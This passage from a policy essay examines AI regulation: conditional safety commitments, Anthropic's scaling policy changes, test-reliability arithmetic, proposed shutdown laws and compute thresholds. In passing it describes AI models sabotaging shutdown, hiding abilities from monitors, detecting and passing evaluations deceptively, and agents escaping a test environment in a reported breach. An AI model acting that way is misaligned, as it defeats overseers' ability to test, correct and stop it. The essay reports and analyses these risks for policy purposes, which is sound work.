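Legislatures can also make a developer's duties increase as its model becomes more dangerous. An if-then commitment is a promise or legal duty that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must add filters strong enough to block that help. The commitment needs a test that shows whether the condition is met.

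Conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 2050 can sign the same commitment, because the second person thinks it will require nothing of them for decades. They can keep their different forecasts as long as they would agree when the condition has been met, but getting that agreement has been the hard part.

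### From the first policies to the first trigger

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how he and METR developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He hoped written commitments would push companies to work harder on safeguards and give governments tested practices to put into law. He also hoped for wider agreement about which models were dangerous. A voluntary pause across the industry was not a main aim. METR's first post on the idea included an escape clause, under which a cautious company might keep going if its rivals were racing ahead. The company would first have to exhaust the alternatives and tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

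Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards should apply, and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, because nobody yet knew what safeguards those models would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

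Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It had not established that a model was dangerous, and Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

When it published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and wrote that evaluation science could not provide "dispositive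 answers".

The company had run into the same difficulty with AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating such work, but admitted that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, although the policy required a case about such risks only if the model had crossed the threshold.

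OpenAI has handled doubt similarly. It labelled GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution. Reuters reported that in August 2026, before OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the company said it could not rule that level out and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Both companies have in effect replaced the condition "if the model is dangerous" with "if we cannot show that it isn't". This errs on the side of safety, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

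Karnofsky credits the commitment with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, on chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a public promise. A commenter on his post estimated that anyone could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, a tiny part of the time it would take to build a weapon. The estimate deserves little weight, because the commenter had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Even so, a developer can add the safeguard it promised without achieving the intended protection.

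A company can also change the safeguard. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic amended that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons as damaging as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model show that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak it or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those of level 3, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers about the most worrying threats.

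Anthropic may still pause if its safeguards fall short, but it no longer commits to doing so. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, and it grades its own progress on those goals. The goals are easier to check than a capability threshold because they concern the company's own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. It had compared the system with its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. But Anthropic chose this goal itself, and it deliberately chooses goals it thinks it can reach.

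Anthropic defended the change mainly as a response to competition, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

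Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also expects a long period in which developers can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He thinks a company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

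The commenter called the change a broken promise. Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and many had dismissed his warnings that the company would have to weaken its security commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. Nathan Calvin, who had supported SB 1047, also included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about the company, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

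Karnofsky's point about pressure is convincing because he worked on the assessments and the admission reflects badly on his employer. But it supports taking the assessment away from the company as much as it supports removing the consequence. The argument from competition is also much weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise, since a law binds every developer in the country, though not those abroad. Karnofsky himself thinks governments can't leave the matter to companies.

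Anthropic has since slowed down without promising to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training the company's next model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. This somewhat supports the view that a company can be cautious without binding itself. But Anthropic chose when to slow down and for how long, and outsiders could not have predicted either from its policy. Amodei also wrote in his November essay that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but the only test for it is the company's opinion.

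### When a test should change the decision

Some of the trouble with thresholds is that an imperfect test changes the probability that a model is dangerous without settling the question. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 70 percent of safe ones. It flags 16 dangerous models and 24 safe ones, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 20 to 40 percent. It clears 60 models, four of them dangerous, so the probability for a cleared model falls to about 6.7 percent.

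Suppose also that safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. They are worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 1 percent. Since that probability is still 6.7 percent after a negative result, the developer should add them whatever the test shows. A negative result would justify leaving them out only if the test caught more than about 97 percent of dangerous models.

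A developer that added safeguards only after a positive result would do much worse than one that ignored the test and added them to every model. It would lose an average of 0.4 per model by adding safeguards to 40 percent of models, and an average of 4 by losing 100 on each of the 4 percent that were dangerous but passed. The total is 4.4, compared with 1 for adding safeguards to every model.

The answer is different for more expensive measures:

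| Cost of the safeguards | Expected cost if always added | If added only after a positive result | If never added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 24 | 20 |

With these numbers, the test should affect the decision only if the safeguards cost between about 6.7 and 40. This fits Anthropic's experience. The company could add filters at a reasonable cost without knowing whether it needed them, but a long pause would have been so expensive that it would have needed much clearer evidence to justify one. If-then commitments therefore depend most on good tests when the required response is drastic.

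The company's own calculation may differ from society's. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, cheap safeguards are worthwhile to it only when the risk exceeds 10 percent. It would add them after a positive result and skip them after a negative one, which lowers its own expected cost from 1 to 0.8. A company could therefore sincerely prefer a duty that depends on the test when an unconditional one would be better for the public.

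The calculation assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevented only a tenth of the loss, society's threshold for adding them would also be 10 percent, and a negative result would be a reason to leave them out. Regulators therefore need to test the safeguards as carefully as the model.

Running more tests could also help. Two independent negative results would lower the probability of danger to 2 percent, and three would lower it to about 0.6 percent, although only about a third of safe models would pass all three. But if a dangerous model passed the first test because it detected that it was being tested, it would probably pass the others for the same reason.

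### Choosing where to put the line

A legislature could trigger the duty before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic tried this in its first policy with a safety buffer, meant to give warning before further scaling pushed a model past the threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in the policy, and that its techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind, and it had relied on rough ones instead.

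An early warning also flags more safe models. If the pass mark in the example were lowered until the test caught 98 percent of dangerous models but cleared only 20 percent of safe ones, a negative result would still leave a 2.4 percent chance of danger, because so few safe models would pass. The developer would be adding safeguards to 84 percent of its models, and adding them to all would be simpler.

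Another option is to use a proxy that is easier to measure than danger. Laws already do this by basing coverage on a company's revenue or the cost of training a model. Anthropic's policy does it for AI research. Its threshold counts as crossed if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a main cause. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

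Even that needed correction, because the wording in version 3.0 could have meant either that AI progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The company activated part of its policy the same month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A numerical threshold narrows disagreement, but people can still argue about whether "nearly twice" is close enough and what caused the increase. A measure of past progress also gives little warning if the pace changes suddenly.

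The law can instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer would have to make a "strong argument" that its model will not cause or enable a catastrophe. The company thinks outside bodies, ideally backed by national regulation, should decide whether the argument is good enough. This avoids choosing a test in advance, but Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

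When the evidence is poor, whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose. In the example, a developer that had to show that the probability of danger was below 1 percent would fail even after a negative test result, and a government that had to show that the model was more likely than not dangerous would fail even after a positive one. Legislators who leave the burden unclear, or treat it as a technicality, may therefore settle most cases without meaning to. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense for cheap safeguards, but doing so for a ban on release would hold back many safe models, since 80 of the 100 in the example are safe.

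Temporary safeguards are a reasonable compromise if someone uses the time to gather evidence. But they could become permanent by default, as level 3 may have done. An expiry date would prevent this but would reward a developer for letting the study run late. A better rule would end the safeguards only after the developer had paid for an agreed study and an outside body had reviewed the results. The study would also have to finish before a new model made it obsolete.

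### Stopping a model by court order

Emergency powers are if-then commitments by the state, usually to drastic action. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a frontier model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, officials could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

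Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models, and would have to report any such risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

The draft bill sets a harder test for the government than Anthropic's earlier statements suggested. According to Axios, Amodei wrote in June that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards, which would mean the developer had to show that it did. The company's policy framework that month referred to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The bill also requires that the risk be imminent and that officials convince a judge. An Anthropic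 spokesperson said the bill reflected the framework.

Calvin complained that the draft set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

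Imminence is the most doubtful part of the test. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused damage on this scale. A model could still pose a risk, but this record may make a judge reluctant to call the risk imminent. Biological weapons are a particular problem because they take a long time to make. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for up to 39 sessions on only part of the process. A block would do the most good when the model is released, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, but an attack might still be months away at that point.

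A good reason to involve a judge is that a government might use a safety law to punish a developer it dislikes. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and on 12 June new export controls forced the company to cut off access to two of its models until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. That history gives Anthropic an obvious interest in limiting officials' powers, but anyone who worries about such misuse shares that interest.

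Court review need not require strong proof from the start. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders, which briefly preserve the situation until they can hear both sides. Suppose that permanently blocking a model would cause a loss of 50, while releasing it would cause a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. After a positive test, the probability of danger is 40 percent, so releasing the model has an expected loss of 40, compared with 50 for blocking it. A short halt that caused a loss of 2 could allow a second, independent test of the same quality. If that test were also positive, the probability of danger would rise to 64 percent and blocking the model would be worthwhile. If it were negative, the probability would fall to 16 percent and the developer could release the model. Halting and testing again has an expected loss of 35, which is lower than that of blocking or releasing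 the model immediately. A law could therefore accept weaker evidence for a halt of a few weeks than for an indefinite ban, provided that someone could run a useful second test in that time.

### Shutting down a model after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took a different approach two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The main kinds of incident are:

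- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A trigger based on events avoids much of the problem with tests. Investigators can find out whether a model disabled its shutdown system without estimating how dangerous the model is, though proving that it concealed an intention would be difficult. Most of the listed incidents could also happen before anyone was hurt. But if a laboratory test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the secretary could not issue an emergency order on that evidence alone, so for that kind of danger the bill might allow action only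 after an attack.

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

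The bill would require a company to obey an order even while asking the secretary to reconsider it. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have 48 hours to make its request, which would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Requiring the company to obey first makes sense when a model is actively doing harm, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a mistaken one could last until an official or a court reversed it.

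Adam Thierer told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that officials probably could not use such a power quickly enough to resolve a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, however, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can shut down their systems will win more customers and release products sooner.

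Thierer may be right about officials' speed, but the bill would also require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their own models. That duty would apply before any incident and would not depend on a judgement about how dangerous a model is. Officials could check compliance with a drill, telling a company to shut down a test version and timing how long it takes. A drill would not show whether the company could stop a model that resisted shutdown, or one whose weights someone had already copied to computers elsewhere.

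As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new session began in January.

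## How can rules be kept up to date as the science changes?

The triggers in these bills reflect what legislators knew in 2026, and some will probably be wrong within a few years. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), agreement on a rule is often so hard to reach that institutions prefer to keep it even when new evidence suggests changing it. Some scholars therefore want lawmakers to plan a rule's revision when they write it.

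### Planning the revision in advance

Under planned adaptive regulation, lawmakers adopt a rule together with a set programme for gathering evidence and revising the rule. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), this requires the government to commit in advance to reconsidering the rule from scratch and to make a systematic effort to collect new facts in time to use them.

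McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found five that both collected evidence about how rules had worked and changed the rules. Some of the others changed rules without collecting such evidence, and some studied the rules but never changed them. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Their search was informal and may have missed some programmes, but it suggests that promising a review is much easier than carrying one out.

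*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Frontier AI has all four features that the paper says make these technologies hard to regulate: people know little about them at first, they keep changing, they may bring extreme harms or benefits, and companies react to the rules, for example by finding ways around them.

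A law that has to define which models it covers could apply the approach like this:

1. It adopts a provisional rule, covering any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. It names the uncertainty, which is whether models below that line are really much less dangerous than models above it.
3. It funds the evidence, by paying a government institute to test models on both sides of the line.
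4. It fixes a date by which an agency must publish a review of the results.
5. It requires the agency to move the line or explain why it should stay.

Testing models below the law's threshold is essential because their developers have no duty to report anything. Reviewers who relied on developers' reports could discover that the law covered harmless models, but not that it missed dangerous ones.

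Agencies have reasons to neglect this work. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, point out that American agencies need White House clearance to request information from companies, which takes time. An agency may also leave data collection out of a new rule because it would count toward the rule's costs. Outside researchers are unlikely to fill the gap. McCray and colleagues argue that scientists and their funders have little reason to keep studying the question behind a decision that looks permanent, though a planned review gives them one.

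In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. That separation would ease the pressure Karnofsky felt when Anthropic assessed its own models. An institute such as AISI could report how capable a model is and leave another body to decide how to respond.

### Dates, triggers and discretion

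A law can set a date for its own revision, require revision when evidence reaches a specified threshold, or let an agency decide when to revise it. Bennear and Wiener make a related distinction between adjustments that an official decides on and adjustments that happen automatically.

Bennear and Wiener found, preliminarily, that agencies are more likely to review rules periodically when a statute specifically requires it. They also found little research on the best interval between reviews. The interval matters a great deal for AI. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by two thirds every year. A computing-power threshold that was right at the start would be three times too high after one year and 81 times too high after four. Yearly reviews would keep the error small, but they take staff away from other work and may be superficial when the question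 is hard.

Evidence can prompt a revision as soon as one is needed. A law could automatically lower its threshold whenever a model below it matches the models above it on an agreed set of tests. But one faulty result could then bring dozens of harmless models under the law. It would be safer for such a match to require the agency to open a review within, say, 90 days and then decide whether to lower the threshold.

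An agency with full discretion could update its rules faster than either method allows, but it might also never update them. McCray and colleagues see some good reasons for leaving rules alone. Companies may resist complying with a rule that might soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Some officials also told them that writing new rules already stretched their budgets, so they could not afford to re-examine old ones. Discretion therefore works best when combined with a fixed deadline, so that the agency can act early but cannot delay indefinitely.

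### Why the law counts operations

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same figure.

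No research shows that models become dangerous at either number. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that training computation appealed to regulators for practical reasons. Models had improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power and data, so the size of a training run roughly predicted what the model could do. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Only a few rich companies can afford such runs, so the duties fall on those best able to meet them. Developers can also estimate the amount of computation before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

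The forecast has become less reliable for several reasons. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold comes to cover companies far from the frontier. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the threshold also starts to miss capable models. If the number of operations needed falls by two thirds a year, it drops about ninefold in two years, which is nearly the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

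Developers have also found a way to improve models after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better with more computing power per question. The operations it uses to answer do not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a smaller successor, o3-mini, soon matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although its training probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also ask why hundreds of small models working together should count as less dangerous than one large model.

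Even the number of operations can be counted in different ways. A training run may fail halfway and restart, and a developer may use one model to write the training text for another. It could be reasonable to include or exclude the computation in either case, and a company close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the method that kept it below. SB 53 closes one gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but it does not count the computation used when the model is run.

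Training compute still has some use as a measure. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators were then likely to set, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would still cover the leading models. It would also cover a growing number of models that no longer mattered, and it would miss small models that had become surprisingly capable.

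### DeepSeek and the $100 million line

The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Winter and Bullock argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the cost test more or less obsolete in January 2025, within months of the bill's passage. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, which was among the best reasoning models of the time.

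The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on that base model, V3, which multiplies about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. This excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $300,000, so a competitor could not have built a company like DeepSeek for $6 million.

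These omissions do little to weaken the legal argument. SB 1047 counted only the computing power used in training, at the market price for renting it, so it would also have excluded salaries and chip purchases. V3 would have reached $100 million only if the training that DeepSeek left out cost about 17 times as much as the training it reported. V3 would also have fallen below the law's computing threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the Californian threshold and a third of the European one.

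Winter and Bullock are right that a model close to the frontier would have escaped the bill, and Governor Newsom's objection that smaller models might prove just as dangerous looks better in hindsight. But calling the bill "obsolete" goes too far. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote six months later that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so SB 1047 would probably still have covered the largest American training runs. It would no longer have covered companies that caught up cheaply. Nobody has shown that R1 was dangerous enough to regulate, but if it was, that gap is serious, especially because DeepSeek published the model's weights.

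The cost test could also exclude a model simply because computing had become cheaper, even if training became no more efficient. At the price DeepSeek assumed, 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $170 million, so a model trained with that much computing would have met both tests and been covered by the law. If the price of computing halved, the same training would cost $85 million and the law would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

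### Who can change the number

Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency define which models the law covers. SB 1047, the EU AI Act and SB 53 divide this power differently.

| Law | Which models it covers | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | An agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost |
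| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and other models the Commission designates | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

The agency's power under SB 1047 to change the compute threshold would have done little to regulate cheap models, because the bill also had a cost test. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, V3 would have cost too little for the law to apply. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. Start-ups could rely on that reassurance because the agency could not remove the test.

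The European Commission has more freedom to change its threshold of 10²⁵. It can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the rules can still cover a capable model trained with less compute. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has too few staff to examine every model and needs a simple cutoff.

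The Act applies to "models", and the Commission cannot change that. Caputo warns that systems and agents built from models may become the greater source of risk. Winter and Bullock add that it is often unclear when a modified model becomes a new one, with all the duties that follow. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address this by giving a company that modifies someone else's model the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The guidelines are easy to revise, but a court could reject them, and the EU would need to amend the Act itself to regulate something other than models. It can amend laws quickly under pressure. The AI Omnibus went from proposal to law in less than a year because a deadline was close.

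California leaves changes to its legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology, and recommend any changes. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training. These preferences are sensible, but they favour definitions based on computing operations or dollars over ones based on measured danger, however good the tests for danger become.

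SB 53 also provides no programme for testing models below its compute threshold, so the department will have to rely on whatever evidence others produce. The legislature can ignore any change the department recommends. California might then study its rules at length without revising them, as McCray and colleagues found in some other programmes.

A legislature that distrusts agencies could delegate a smaller power. It might let the agency set the compute threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, and reserve any change outside that range for itself. Winter and Bullock likewise suggest limiting what an agency may decide and keeping it answerable to elected officials, because giving it broad control of an important technology raises democratic and constitutional objections.

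### Expiry dates, standards and safe harbours

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of a law normally need a majority to repeal it, but under a sunset clause they only have to block its renewal, so a good rule can lapse if the legislature is deadlocked. Legislators may also renew a bad rule in a hurry because they fear having none.

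Letting only the threshold expire would be less drastic. A law could lower the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to a third of that if nobody has confirmed or replaced it after two years. The duties would continue, and the affected companies would have a reason to want the review finished on time. But a badly chosen fallback could extend the law to many developers who pose little risk.

A law can also refer to a technical standard "as amended", so that each new edition changes the legal requirement without a vote. This gives some of the power to make law to a private body, whose experts often work for the companies that have to comply. United States federal regulations cannot be updated automatically in this way. An agency that writes a standard into a regulation adopts one particular edition and has to amend the regulation to adopt the next, so the requirement becomes outdated if the agency neglects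 to amend it. Automatic updating is easier to defend for narrow technical questions. For instance, a standards body could decide how to count failed training runs, while elected legislators set the threshold for the number of operations.

An agency can instead publish non-binding guidance with a safe harbour, which means that any company that follows the guidance counts as having obeyed the law. The agency can revise the guidance quickly, and companies know what counts as compliance. But a company can keep relying on old guidance for legal protection after its own engineers have learned that it is wrong. Cautious companies may also treat the guidance as compulsory, which lets an agency impose rules without the public comment that rules normally require.

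SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting duties are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that complies with it then satisfies California's reporting requirement. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal duties no longer qualify, but this protects the public only if the office monitors them for changes. For safety testing, a legislature could add that a company loses the safe harbour for following a recommended test once it knows that the test misses a serious danger.

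### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this trouble by basing coverage on the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and an official without technical expertise can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

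They compare AI developers with banks. A medicine normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer can create danger by letting a spy steal a valuable training method, failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or combining a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker model that has it. A law that regulated each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

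Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it had found in its models, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan would be wary of making coverage depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public still relies on developers for most of what it knows about those abilities.

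The obvious way to evade the rule is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat businesses under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, a split would be easy to spot. This is convincing for companies in one country, but a foreign developer's accounts would be harder to check.

A law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss small companies if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem that Winter and Bullock see in DeepSeek. A company that matched the leaders while spending $500 million a year would escape a $1 billion spending threshold, just as DeepSeek's V3 would have escaped SB 1047.

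Spending is still a better measure of a developer's size than revenue, which SB 53 uses. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would avoid most of SB 53's duties, even if it trained the world's most capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine criteria for the company with criteria for the model. The strongest combination would probably put continuing duties on the biggest spenders and let an agency designate exceptional models from other developers, as the European Commission can.

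### Can a law be written to last?

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, argues that lawmakers cannot make AI law "future-proof", as they often promise to do with technology laws, because new abilities appear that nobody could have predicted from earlier systems. His best evidence is the AI Act, whose drafters had to add a chapter on general-purpose models partway through.

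Schrepel checked eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for adaptability. Most of the laws require someone to collect data about their effects, but six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. He wants principles to stay in the main law while technical thresholds move to instruments that officials can change quickly. He also wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to be able to force a review when the evidence meets conditions fixed in advance.

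Counting clauses shows what a law permits but not how officials will use it, and laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 are too recent to provide much evidence. Schrepel also makes the AI Act sound more rigid than it is when he writes that the Commission can modify only its annexes, because the Commission can also change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is in the main text. Letting more people force a review could backfire, because a company that disliked a rule could help its allies demand repeated reviews, leaving the regulator little time for other work.

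The best argument for writing rules to last is that broad wording goes out of date slowly, but someone must keep deciding what it covers. A law that covered "the most capable general-purpose models of their time" would have applied to the leading models of 2023 and would still apply to those of 2026. But a developer could not tell from those words whether its own model was included, so an agency or a court would have to decide each year as the models changed. Caputo argues that detail gives a rule its meaning but can become a trap when the technology changes.

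A procedure for changing the law can become outdated too, because it covers only the parts that its drafters thought might need to change. The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but that may not help if the danger comes from large groups of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature could let an agency choose the unit of regulation as well as the threshold. But legislators would then be voting for a law without knowing whom it would cover, which is the kind of uncertainty that start-ups feared before the $100 million threshold was added to SB 1047.

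## Has adaptive regulation worked for other technologies?

Governments have often had to regulate a technology before anyone understood its dangers, and have sometimes revised the rules as they learned more. Four American examples are recombinant DNA research, accelerated drug approval, nuclear power and home audio recording. These cases can't show how often adaptive rules succeed, because writers on regulation tend to choose cases that are famous, well documented or useful to their argument. The closest thing to a count is the informal search by McCray and colleagues.

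### Recombinant DNA research

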